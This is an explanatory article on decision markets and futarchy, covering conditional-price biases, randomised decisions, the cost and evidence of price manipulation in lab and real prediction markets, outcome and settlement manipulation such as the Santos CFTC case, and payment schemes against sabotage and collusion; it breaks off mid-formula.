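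The test confirmed that a conditional price can be far from the causal probability even when everyone knows the odds. A price of 90 cents would be about right if traders thought there was a 14% chance of the market picking the wrong coin after the reveal. But Dynomight conceded, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, that the prices were no longer misleading when the market closed. The test therefore showed a problem with the early prices and not with the final choice, since a decision maker who waited until the close could expect heads about 84% of the time by flipping B if it always landed heads and A otherwise.

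The Manifold article calls the setup artificial because traders knew the exact odds, the rules scheduled a reveal, and the prices alone determined the result. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, which republics must guard against but which doesn't discredit them altogether. But the problem requires only a chance that traders will learn something important between setting a price and the decision, not exact odds or a scheduled reveal.

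Dynomight described a second version without a guaranteed reveal. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market, and a 2 reveals B's nature. The two are equally likely to come up first, so this version corresponds to the middle row of the table. Hanson agrees that B's price would stay well above 59 cents until the choice, and that relying on that price would be a mistake.

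Hanson proposes preventing new information from arriving between the pricing and the decision. The decision maker should announce when the decision will be made, measure prices over a short period, and pay more for information just beforehand to bring out any news. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the decision maker should open a new market before each possible moment, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. A contract on flipping B now would then be worth 59 cents, because the chance of later news would no longer raise the value of a bet that stands.

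This should correct the ranking if traders have no private information left to reveal, but it needs active traders at every possible decision point. It also conflicts with averaging prices over several days, as MetaDAO does, because news can arrive after many of the prices that determine the decision.

### Why a different payment formula does not help

Dynomight also argued that no payment formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if the organiser cancels and refunds all bets when the final price is below some threshold. The argument covers any formula based on the price the trader paid, the final price and the outcome.

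Suppose two traders both see a 50% chance that the bets on a coin will stand. They agree about everything that would happen if the bets stand, including an 80% chance of heads, but disagree about the cases in which the price ends too low and the bets are refunded. One thinks the coin would land heads 40% of the time in those cases, and the other thinks 10%. The first trader's overall estimate of heads is therefore 60%, and the second's is 45%. Because they disagree only about cases that end in a refund, any given bid has the same expected payment for both, and no payment formula can give one a reason to bid 60 cents and the other a reason to bid 45.

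Chen and colleagues prove that every action needs some chance of being taken, and their proof has the same structure. Both arguments show that payments can't draw out beliefs about cases the organiser never scores. Dynomight's argument is about price levels and doesn't show that the wrong action will have the highest price. Whether it does depends on what traders might learn and when. The argument also doesn't apply to a trader who already knows the final price, because that trader knows whether the bet will stand.

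### Can approval become a sign of good times?

Another critic argued in January 2026 that a market can itself create a correlation between a decision and welfare. In the critic's example, someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders believe the market would approve it mainly when the economy is strong, so they expect approval to coincide with high national welfare. On this argument, the market could approve the statue even though it is a waste of money. It could also reject a useful bailout, because approving one would suggest that a crisis was coming.

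For example, suppose good and bad times are equally likely, with welfare of 100 and 50, and the statue lowers welfare by one point. If traders expect approval in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, they forecast welfare of 89 with the statue and 60 without it. The forecast is 29 points higher with the statue, even though the statue lowers welfare.

But these prices would not hold if everyone had the same information when the market closed. Approval would be certain, so it would no longer be evidence about the economy, and welfare with the statue would average 74. Traders would sell the approval contracts down to 74. Someone could then buy rejection contracts, raising their price from 60 to just above 74, which would get the statue rejected and make those contracts worth 75. Traders can keep believing that approval signals a good economy only if they still expect news or have private information,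 or if the decision depends on older prices. The critic is right that a market can pay traders for guessing which circumstances will lead to a policy's approval, but the stronger claim that this happens by default needs more support.

The critic's practical evidence comes from Ford, which once ran internal markets on how customers would rate possible car features if the company tested them. Traders overestimated the ratings of features with low and middling market prices, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. Ordinary optimism would also explain the overestimates.

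Some critics describe the problem as futarchy following evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, whereas causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* observes that this comparison can mislead, because the two theories agree about most everyday decisions. For example, a chair who knows their own motives learns nothing about themselves by firing someone, so both theories recommend the firing if it would raise the share price. Traders do learn something from the firing, so their prices can be wrong even about an everyday decision.

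### What random decisions repair

If bets stand only when a lottery picks the action, the choice reveals nothing about the chair's motives, the economy or what other traders know. The conditional and causal probabilities are then equal, which corrects both the price levels and the ranking. Dynomight proposed such a lottery in 2022, with a 5% chance of a random decision, and *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes one with a 0.1% chance. Despite its title, the post removes the flaw by changing the design, which requires larger payments or pooled questions.

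The post also claims that real markets already do something similar, because people's decisions are partly random. It estimates that when President Trump announced tariffs, share prices moved only about 10% as far as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to stay. Traders expected the government to respond to the fall in prices, but they weren't certain it would. This unpredictability is a poor substitute for a lottery, because a president who ignores the markets may also do other things that affect share prices.

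Making some decisions at random does little good if every bet still counts equally. If the market approves the statue in 80% of good times, deciding 5% of cases by coin toss lowers that figure only to 78.5%. Dividing each payment by the probability of the action works much better, because it gives full weight to cases where the action was unlikely. A contract on coin B would again be worth 59 cents. Dynomight's 2022 post describes a similar scheme for banned commenters, in which the blogger considers one in ten of the low-priced appeals and makes the bets on them ten times as large.

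Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise have approved, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of outcomes without a proposal, though estimates of outcomes with one could still be biased. A reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random draw, and they probably would. If the market approves 500 of 1,000 proposals, the lottery rejects 25 of them and the market rejects the other 500. Fewer than 5% of rejections are then random, so the price conditional on rejection still mostly reflects proposals that the market turned down.

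Randomisation also works only for choices that the organiser controls. Someone wondering how a lawsuit from Apple would turn out can't make Apple sue at random. For elections, Hanson has suggested letting bets stand only if the vote is nearly tied, when the winner is almost random. But as Dynomight points out, a narrow result can itself have effects. If one candidate's supporters would riot after a narrow defeat, the market would make the other candidate look dangerous, even if that candidate would be the better president after a clear win.

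## Trading to move the price: what it costs and what experiments found

Suppose a recruiter will earn a $500 commission if the manager hires developer A. The commission is an outside stake, and the theorems about honest reporting don't cover traders who have one. A scoring rule can make a false report expensive, but a trader with a large enough stake will make it anyway. The stake needed depends on the size of the market and on who is ready to trade against the recruiter.

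### What a false price costs

Take an ordinary prediction market that uses the logarithmic rule. The price is p, which is also the true chance of the event, and a manipulator moves it to r. If the event happens, the manipulator receives b ln(r/p), and if it doesn't, b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)). Both formulas can give a loss. Weighting them by p and 1 − p and reversing the sign gives the manipulator's expected cost:

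b × [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))].

The cost is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. With b = $1,000, moving the price from 40% to 60% costs about $81 on average. The manipulator needs $405 up front to buy 811 contracts, which together have a 40% chance of paying $811 and a 60% chance of paying nothing.

Small distortions are cheap because the cost rises roughly with the square of the price's distance from its correct value. Moving the price from a correct 50% to 55% costs about $5, to 60% about $20, and to 70% about $87.

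A trader who knows the true chance expects to gain the same $81 by moving the price back from 60% to 40%. Pushing it up again costs the manipulator another $81. Holding the price against ten such corrections would cost about $811 on average and require ten times the cash. A manipulator who trades just before the market closes may have to pay only once.

In a decision market, the cost also depends on which bets stand. Suppose A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and B has an 80% chance, and the prices match these chances. Each candidate has a separate logarithmic market with b = $1,000. The table gives the expected cost of several ways the recruiter could put A ahead, first under the max rule and then under a rule that gives the favourite a 90% chance of the job and divides payments by the probability of the action taken.

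| Recruiter's move | Max rule, if nobody responds | Max rule, if someone restores the prices | Payments divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A to just above 80% | $105 | $0 | $105 |
| Lower B to just below 60% | $0 | $92 | $92 |
| Move both to about 70%, with A slightly ahead | $23 | $26 | $48 |

Under the max rule, the recruiter can lower B's price or raise A's, the same choice a manipulator without a stake faces. Lowering B's price costs nothing if it works, but anyone who restores it can expect to earn the $92 that the recruiter then loses. Raising A's price costs $105 if it works, but nobody gains by correcting A's price alone.

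In MetaDAO's markets, too, someone who wants a proposal to pass can push down the price on the "fail" side, and those trades cost nothing if the proposal passes. Because MetaDAO averages prices over the voting period, the manipulator has to keep the price down for much of that time, which gives other traders more time to notice the bargain.

Dividing the payments restores the full cost, whatever anyone does afterward, and rewards people who correct either price. But the recruiter can still profit from an attack. The cheapest one costs $48 and raises A's chance of the job from 10% to 90%, which is worth $400 to a recruiter with a $500 commission. The manager could raise the cost of that attack to $400 by setting b at about $8,300. But if both markets opened at 50%, the manager could then lose as much as $57,000. This would happen in the unlikely case that traders correctly pushed the less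 favoured developer's price to an extreme and the draw then picked that developer.

### Compensating the trader

A decision maker who knows that an expert has a stake in the decision can pay the expert to disregard it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier gives the example of a company's chief strategy officer who asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product. The officer will authorise development if the chance of high demand is above some threshold. The division head would gain influence from the project, so they have a reason to exaggerate that chance.

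Suppose the threshold is 50% and the division head values the project at $1,000, whether or not the product sells. Boutilier's simplest compensation rule pays experts whatever they lose by not getting the decision they prefer. Here the company pays the division head $1,000 if it drops the product and nothing if it goes ahead. The division head gains $1,000 either way, and so has no reason to lie.

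The division head also has no reason to forecast carefully, since every forecast leaves them with the same $1,000. Boutilier therefore proves more generally that an expert does best by reporting honestly if and only if the payment equals a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision taken. With a strictly proper score, the expert does best by giving an accurate forecast. If the benefit depends on how the product sells, as it would for a division head who would lose power if it failed, the company subtracts the benefit that goes with the actual result.

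Boutilier shows that the company can't guarantee honesty unless it knows the size of the stake, but a small error does limited harm. Suppose the company values the stake at $900 when it is really $1,000, so the division head still gains $100 if development goes ahead. The company also pays a quadratic score worth $10,000 per point. If the division head believes the chance of high demand is q, which is below 50%, reporting 50% to get the project approved lowers the expected score by 2(0.5 − q)² points. That loss is worth less than the $100 gain only if q is above about 43%. The company may therefore develop a product with a 45% chance of high demand, which is close to its 50% threshold, but the division head won't lie about one with a 20% chance. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind and notes that the penalty for errors has to be strong only near the thresholds where the decision changes.

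These rules suit a hiring committee or a company's own staff, where the decision maker knows who is giving the advice and often needs it. In an open market, the sponsor may not know who is trading, and anyone who expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate their stake.

### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Hanson's answer to manipulation is that a manipulator who is willing to lose money should draw better-informed traders into the market to earn it. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) turns this idea into a formal model.

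Hanson and Oprea started from a standard model of the kind that the economist Albert Kyle introduced. In it, some traders know something about a contract's value, and others, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The price setter sees the total of all orders but not who placed them, and estimates the contract's value from that total. To this model they added a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target and dislikes a miss in proportion to the square of its size. The other traders don't know exactly what the target is.

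More uncertainty about a manipulator's target can improve the forecast. Suppose everyone expects the manipulator to buy 500 contracts, give or take 300. The other traders allow for the 500 in advance, so it has no effect on the price. The average target likewise makes no difference in Hanson and Oprea's model. The unpredictable 300 acts as noise, which helps informed traders by hiding their orders. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, doubling the noise leads an informed trader to trade twice as much and earn twice the profit, while the price stays exactly as accurate as before. If traders can spend some of the extra profit on research, the price becomes more accurate.

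The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* argues that rich interests with legislative agendas would be good for markets on climate change, as long as almost anyone can trade and people know that those interests want to manipulate the price.

The argument needs several conditions that a real market may not meet. An early version of the paper, Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral and can learn more by making an effort. Risk-neutral traders with enough money will keep betting against a false price however large the bet becomes, but real traders have limited money and limited willingness to risk it. There must also be useful information to find and enough time to find it. Finally, traders must suspect that a manipulator is present and be right, on average, about which way the manipulator is pushing the price.

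In Hanson and Oprea's argument, informed traders earn money by correcting a false price. But in a decision market that follows the max rule, if the recruiter raises A's price to the top, a trader who brings it down gets a refund instead of a profit. Their argument therefore applies more directly to a decision market that divides its payments.

### Manipulators in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments let researchers decide who the manipulators are and what they gain. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter published an experiment in which people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half the traders one of the two amounts it would not pay and told the rest the second, so the traders as a group knew the answer. Without manipulators, the price usually reflected the answer. The experimenters then offered some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. Deck,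 Lin and Porter (2011) explain in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the other traders knew which way the manipulators would push the price and allowed for it, and the manipulation had no effect.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues tested whether manipulators could deceive people who only watch the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Observers without clues earned a fixed prize for guessing the value correctly. In some sessions, the experimenters chose a target value without regard to the truth and paid certain traders a bonus that rose with the share of observers who guessed it. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

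Deck and colleagues thought these manipulators had weak incentives. Each bore the losses on their own trades, but all of them gained from a false price, so each would rather let the others pay to create it. Deck and colleagues therefore designed a market that favoured the manipulator as much as possible.

Eight traders each had 300 units of play money, which the experimenters later exchanged for cash. They traded an asset worth 100 if a "Black" event occurred and nothing if a "White" one did, and again each had a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Forecasters who could watch but not trade divided 100 units between the two events, under a payment scheme that rewarded them for investing according to their beliefs. In 16 of the 20 rounds, a manipulator also traded, knowing which event had occurred and holding 1,200 units, a third of all the money. The manipulator's pay depended only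 on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong event. Everyone knew that a manipulator might be active but not in which rounds.

Deck and colleagues compared the average price in each round with the price implied by all eight clues together. For example, if six of the eight pointed to Black, that price would be 94.

| | Correlation of average price with pooled clues |
|---|---|
| No manipulators | 0.69 |
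| No manipulators, traders given 50% more money | 0.59 |
| Manipulators in 16 of 20 rounds | 0.02 |

The manipulators destroyed nearly all the information in the price. Forecasters who had taken part in an earlier session did no better than chance. Newcomers tended to invest in the wrong event, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

The manipulators also made money in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, although the experimenters didn't pay them for trading profits, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9%. This counts against the view that losses will discourage manipulation. Knowing the answer may explain some of the manipulators' success. They could hide the truth by keeping the price near 50, without driving it to a false extreme, and at that price they could also buy whichever side they knew was underpriced. In rounds with a manipulator,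 the average price was about 8 units from 50, compared with 16 in the other rounds.

The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers to buy and sell, so the balance of outstanding offers still contained information. The highest-earning forecasters paid attention to this balance and ignored the price, while the lowest-earning ones followed the price. Trading volume was also more than 50% higher when a manipulator was active, which could serve as a warning. But a manipulator who knew people were watching the offers could start placing false ones.

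Deck and colleagues' results show that the earlier results don't extend to every manipulator. But they ran only one session of each kind, with a single group of eight traders, which is too little data to estimate how often a manipulator would succeed.

In another experiment that Deck and colleagues describe, Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) programmed a robot to manipulate the price by buying early and selling late, regardless of its losses. The robot raised average prices when the asset's value was low and some of the human traders knew it was low, but it had no significant effect on the last price. It also made a profit. Such a trader is more likely to mislead a decision maker who uses the average price than one who uses the final price, whereas the usual advice about last-minute trades implies the opposite.

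Only one of the laboratory studies, by Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, used markets whose bets depend on a decision. People manipulated the market when they traded alone but not when a second trader was present, which fits the idea that manipulation is deterred only if someone else can respond to it. But these traders wanted to profit from the market itself, and a person with a large outside stake might have been harder to deter.

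Manipulation can also do harm by making people trust the price too little. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base their decisions on a market. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information still in the prices. Suspicion of manipulation had a similar effect, and led managers to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

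### Attempts on real markets

People have long tried to move the odds on elections. *When Predictions Become News*, a review of such attempts, describes how Democrats called the New York betting market "rigged" in 1916, when it favoured Charles Evans Hughes over Woodrow Wilson. Before Berlin's state election in 1999, the headquarters of a party that stood at 4.23% emailed its members asking them to buy. The email said that a newspaper was publishing market prices every day and that many citizens took them for opinion polls. According to Deck and colleagues, manipulating those markets raised prices only briefly.

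On the morning of October 23, 2012, someone placed a large order for Mitt Romney's contracts on Intrade, a betting exchange. The price jumped from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, which implied an almost tied presidential race, and soon fell back. Nobody has confirmed who placed the order or why. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined the individual trades in this market. They point out that such markets are small compared with what a national campaign spends, so manipulating one would be relatively cheap publicity.

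A large bet that moves the price isn't necessarily manipulation. In 2024, a French trader made a winning bet of about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange. Many people suspected an influence campaign, but the trader had commissioned private polls and seems to have wanted to make money. Observers who saw only the price and the orders could not have told whether the trader was seeking profit or influence.

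Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) point out in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that it is also hard to tell whether historical attempts at manipulation had a lasting effect, because nobody knows what the price would have been without them. Researchers can avoid this problem by placing bets at random.

In a study published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer tried to move the odds at racetracks by betting on randomly chosen horses and cancelling the bets about 12 minutes later. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect on the odds had disappeared within about 20 minutes. Since Camerer withdrew the money himself, the study mainly tests whether other bettors followed the false signal, and they didn't. Racetrack bettors may also agree fairly closely about what a horse's odds should be, because races are so frequent.

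Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets on two related markets about the 2000 presidential election, on a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. They also studied a century of suspected attempts to manipulate political betting markets. In nearly every case, prices moved at first, then quickly returned close to their earlier levels. With only 15 bets, they could have missed a small lasting effect.

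Rasooly and Rozzi ran a similar test on a much larger scale. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets on Manifold, where traders used play money that they could donate to charity. In each market, they raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or did nothing, with equal probability. They left out any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, the equivalent of $2.

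The trades opened a gap of ten points between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. After a week, the gap was still about 7.5 points. It was 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 points after 60. Some markets recovered faster than others:

| Type of market | Share of the push that disappeared in a week |
|---|---|
| All markets | 25% |
| Question also on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% |
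| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Number of traders above the median | 33% |
| Number of traders below the median | 17% |
| Quarter of markets with the most traders | 37% |

These comparisons are less certain than the main result because several of the differences are only weakly significant and markets with more traders may differ in other ways too. But even in the busiest markets, the effect was still clearly detectable after a week.

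Play money doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Manifold introduced markets in a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 of them, pushing each price by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again partly reverted, but over the week or so that they observed, prices in the markets they had pushed up stayed higher on average than in those they had pushed down.

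Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the pushes may have lasted because they were small enough to leave a believable price. A jump from 30% to 80% would have attracted more attention. But small pushes can still change a decision, because decision makers often have to choose between actions with similar prices. Raising one action's price by five points and lowering the other's by five would shift the gap between them by ten points, and MetaDAO approves a proposal when one side's average price is only 3% above the other's.

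### Thin markets in 2026

The cost of moving a price varies widely between markets, even on one exchange. *When Predictions Become News* looked at the orders on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, for a contract on JD Vance winning the next presidential election. Moving the price from 30 to 33 cents would have taken a little more than $30,000. The expected loss would be much smaller, about $1,400 if the buyer paid an average of 31.5 cents for contracts worth 30. But other traders would probably have moved the price back at once. A market on Ohio's 2028 Senate race had so few orders that a trader could have moved its price much further for very little money.

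Heavier trading makes a market's price harder to move. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, Tsang and Yang (2026) studied every transaction in Polymarket's market on the 2024 presidential election and found that the effect of a trade of a given size on the price fell more than tenfold as volume grew.

But most political markets remain small. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) covers 7,466 markets on races for Congress. In 87% of them, either traders had bet less than $10,000 in total or a very small number of people held most of the contracts. Four-fifths of those on Polymarket had fewer than 100 accounts trading, and 1% of accounts made 68% of the trades by value. *Building the truth machine* estimates how much it would cost to move the price in each political market on Kalshi and Polymarket by five cents. By its standard,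 only 1.3% of these markets are expensive enough to move that news outlets should report their prices. The estimates may be too low, because some traders use programs that place no visible orders until the price changes.

According to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai news site, one account spent more than $44,000 in Polymarket's small market on the race for governor of California, buying contracts for Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, soon after he entered. His price reached 96%, although only about 4% of voters supported him in polls. A candidate's chance of winning can differ from his share in the polls, but not by that much. Other traders gradually brought the price down, but by then newspapers had reported a surge of support. The account's motive is unknown. Bangkokbiznews also reports that a CNN presenter used a market's odds for the next Speaker of the House on air, although only $16,000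 had been traded in it. In Kalshi markets of about that size, a few hundred dollars might move the price by ten points.

Kalshi replied, according to Fortune (2026), that traders who profit from correct prices keep manipulation in check, and that events priced at 60% on its markets happen nearly 60% of the time. That is good evidence that its prices are right on average, but weak evidence about manipulation. A few false prices among thousands would hardly change the average, and a price that is false for a day can achieve the manipulator's aim before the market settles.

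In an election, a manipulator also needs the higher price to win votes, and the evidence that it would is weak. *When Predictions Become News* cites an experiment in a Massachusetts district where an election had ended in a tie. Before the rerun, researchers told some voters how close the first vote had been, and turnout barely changed. In a decision market that uses the max rule, a manipulator only has to make an action's price the highest to get it chosen.

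### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the manipulators in them faced different obstacles. One obstacle is the amount of money other traders have. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one very rich "whale" who always overestimates a candidate's chances. With their settings, the whale needed about 40% of all the money, or 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error.

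Smart and colleagues also derived a simple formula for the price once it settles. In their model, each trader's demand is proportional to their budget and to the gap between their own estimate and the price. If the whale holds a share s of the money, the price settles where the two sides' demands cancel:

price = (1 − s) × true value + s × whale's estimate.

A whale with 40% of the money whose estimate is ten points too high therefore raises the price by four points. The formula contains no threshold, so 40% is only where the error became large compared with the other errors in the simulation. This whale is a sincere bettor who buys less as the price approaches their estimate, but a manipulator can trade as if they held any estimate. Someone with only 10% of the money could raise the price by the same four points by trading as if the true value were 40 points higher.

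In the simulation, the whale eventually runs out of money because well-informed traders profit at its expense. But in Deck and colleagues' experiment, the manipulator had a third of the money and knew more than anyone else, and each round lasted only three minutes. The ordinary traders had too little money and time to beat the manipulator.

The manipulators on Manifold spent very little, so other traders had enough money to reverse their effects, but those traders didn't know that the prices were wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi's model shows how such errors can last. They simulated 11 traders whose beliefs about an event ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, and had an outsider push the price from 50% to 55%. The price went only about 40% of the way back. The traders already disagreed, and each had limited money and disliked risk, so none of them would bet enough to remove the whole error. The price was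 much harder to move when all the traders believed that the chance was 50%, and it didn't go back at all when they judged the chance only from the market price.

Prices recovered about twice as fast on questions that were also on Metaculus, which may be because an independent estimate gave traders something to check the price against. Knowing which way the manipulator is pushing also helps. Traders in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment knew the direction, while Deck and colleagues' traders knew only that someone might be trying to mislead the forecasters. In Smart and colleagues' simulation, a moderate tendency to follow the price did little harm, but when traders relied on the price completely, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

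Decision markets will often be at a disadvantage here. The price in a presidential election market can be compared with polls and rival exchanges, and thousands of people follow the race closely. A market on what would happen if a small organisation funded a particular project may be the only forecast of that outcome, and it may have only a dozen traders, several of whom know the applicants.

More time before the decision can help either informed traders or a manipulator. The jump in Romney's price did no lasting damage because the election was two weeks away. If someone had been due to act on the price that morning, a few minutes might have been enough to do damage. A longer period gives informed traders more chances to respond and makes a false price more expensive to maintain, provided that somebody does respond. If nobody does, as in many of the Manifold markets, a manipulator can push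 the price early, when it attracts little suspicion, and most of the effect may remain when the decision is made.

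## Changing the outcome or its settlement to win a bet

A trader who pushes a price away from the truth normally expects to lose money on the contracts. But a trader who can change the result can make the bet pay off. One way is outcome manipulation, which means influencing the forecast event itself. Another is to interfere with settlement, the official finding of what happened. In some decision markets, a trader can also write the proposal being decided.

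| Route | Who can use it | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the event | People with some control over it, such as the developer whose deadline is the subject of the bet | How much others will bet at a favourable price; the cost of the act |
| Changing the measurement or ruling | Anyone who can reach the sensor or move the reference price, and any judge | The same, plus the number of independent sources or judges |
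| Writing the proposal | Anyone allowed to submit one | What the proposal pays its author, minus the cost of keeping its price up |

Insider trading may be a crime, and other traders lose by it, but it moves the price toward what is really going to happen. Outcome manipulation, by contrast, changes what happens, and settlement manipulation can make the official result false. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* announces charges in one alleged case of insider trading. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Ken Van Dyke of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the timing of the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

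### Acting on the event

In the hiring example, suppose B's price is 80%, A's is 60%, and the manager uses the max rule. B, or a friend trading for B, could bet that B will be late, and B could then work slowly. At $100 per point of quadratic score, lowering B's price to just above 60% wins about $56 if B is late. Lowering it below 60% would lose B the job and void the bet, so the gap between the two prices limits the gain from a single bet. But if honest traders push the price back up, B can place the same bet again, so the corrections that cost a price manipulator money let a saboteur win more.

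Dividing payments by the probability of each action removes the limit, because bets on B can then count even when B is no longer the favourite. A saboteur could push B's price from 80% to nearly zero and expect to win about $128.

B could also bet on finishing on time and then work harder, which would help the manager. However, B would win only $8 by raising the price from 80% to 100%, because traders already expect B to be punctual, and the biggest rewards come from causing outcomes that traders think are unlikely.

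George Santos, a former member of Congress, traded on an event whose outcome he could decide. On July 31, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, announced a settlement over his trades on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address. According to the summary of the order in Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026), Santos bought "Yes" contracts on Kalshi, asked his followers what suit he should wear to the speech, and sold at a profit after the price rose. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying "No" contracts. On the day of the speech he wrote that he was watching it from an airport, and he sold those contracts at a profit too.

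Santos gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid an equal penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*. Kalshi also imposed its own penalty, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. The CFTC said Santos "controlled" the event, as Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) notes. But the agency's findings concern misleading statements that moved the price, and they don't establish that he missed the speech to win a bet.

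The case was the CFTC's first manipulation charge over a prediction market. Akin Gump explains that insider-trading law did not fit because it covers people who misuse information they owe someone a duty to protect, and Santos was trading on his own plans. If one of his staff had secretly traded on the same plans, they could have faced an insider-trading charge.

### Paying people only for helping

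In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo looked for payments that never reward a forecaster for harming the principal, the person who wants the forecast and pays for it. They call such payments principal-aligned. They warn that a market on terrorist attacks could reward terrorism, and that a company's market on its own product launch could reward sabotage.

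A quadratic market fails this test for anyone who lowers a price. The trader who lowers B's price from 80% to 60% wins $56 if B is late and loses $24 if B is on time, so the trader is $80 better off if B is late. The manager could cancel this difference by promising each trader a bonus if B is on time, but must set the bonus before the trader reports, because a bonus that depended on the report would distort it. The bonus must then be large enough to offset the largest possible bet against B, which requires $320 when the price is 80%. Bonuses for twenty such traders could cost the manager $6,400, while an ordinary quadratic market that opens at 50% costs the manager at most $50 however many people trade.

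Shi and colleagues prove that principal-aligned schemes cannot avoid this kind of expense. In the worst case, such a scheme with n forecasters costs roughly n times as much as one without the protection. A market scoring rule therefore loses its main cost advantage if every trader could sabotage the outcome. A sponsor can save money by paying the bonus only to the few people who can affect the result, if it knows who they are.

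The shares that Oesterheld and Conitzer propose for expert advisers also pass the test, because a shareholder earns more only when the project does better. Most research has treated the problem of people changing an outcome to win a bet separately from the problems that arise when forecasts guide a choice, and *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) calls the two orthogonal. A decision market can have both, since B can influence whom the manager hires and then determine how well the project goes.

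### When the traders decide the result together

*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) shows that people who can each affect the result may cooperate without communicating. In the paper's model, Alice and Bob each form a private opinion, good or bad. A contract pays $1 if both vote "good", 50 cents if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Alice trades first, Bob may then get a chance to trade, and then both vote. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes honestly.

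Suppose the quadratic market opens at 50 cents and Alice moves the price to 75 cents. Everyone can infer that she will vote "good", because that vote brings the result closer to her forecast. If Bob trades, he does best by raising the price to $1 and voting "good" too, whatever he thinks. At $100 per point, Alice earns $37.50 and Bob earns $12.50, so the sponsor pays $50 for a forecast that contains no information about Bob's opinion.

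Alice stops at 75 cents because any higher price would make Bob vote against her. At 75 cents, he earns $12.50 whether or not he agrees with her. If she raised the price to 90 cents, he could vote "bad", which would make the contract worth 50 cents, and earn $32 by lowering the price to match. Agreeing with her would earn him only $2.

In the alternative equilibrium, which occurs only if Bob is unlikely enough to trade, Alice's price is her real expectation of the average vote. With the quadratic rule, if Alice is 90% sure that Bob's opinion is "good", his chance of trading has to be below about 10%. If she has no idea what he thinks, the outcome is collusion however unlikely he is to trade. Even the more informative equilibrium doesn't guarantee honest votes, since Alice tends to vote the way she expects Bob to.

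In this extreme case, these two voters each control half of the result. A two-person project team is similar, but a national election isn't, because one voter has only a tiny effect on the result. Chakraborty and Das apply the model to a market in which students forecast the ratings they themselves would give their instructors. They also apply it to Augur, a blockchain-based exchange where people can both bet on a question and vote on how to settle it.

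### Judges who hold bets

In the hiring example, someone has to decide whether A finished on time. If that person is the manager, they have a stake in the ruling. In the first set of trades, the manager owed traders $25.50 if A was on time and collected $34.50 if A was late, so ruling "late" instead of "on time" was worth $60 to the manager. Traders who suspect that the manager will rule this way have reason to bet on the ruling they expect instead of on whether A will actually finish on time.

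In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) ask when judges who may hold bets will still rule honestly. They make two changes to an ordinary market. First, each contract pays the fraction of judges who report that the event happened, so no single judge can raise the payout from zero to a dollar. Second, the market pairs each judge with another at random and pays them if their reports agree.

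Suppose there are m judges, and one of them holds n contracts. A false report changes the value of each contract by 1/m of a dollar, so the judge can gain n/m dollars by lying. Against this stands the expected loss from disagreeing with a colleague. That loss depends on how clear the question is, which Freeman and colleagues measure with a number δ. It is the chance that a second judge sees a "yes" when the first has seen a "yes", minus the same chance when the first has seen a "no". If k is the size of the agreement payments, the expected loss from lying is kδ/2. Honest reporting is therefore a judge's best choice, provided the other judges are honest, if and only if

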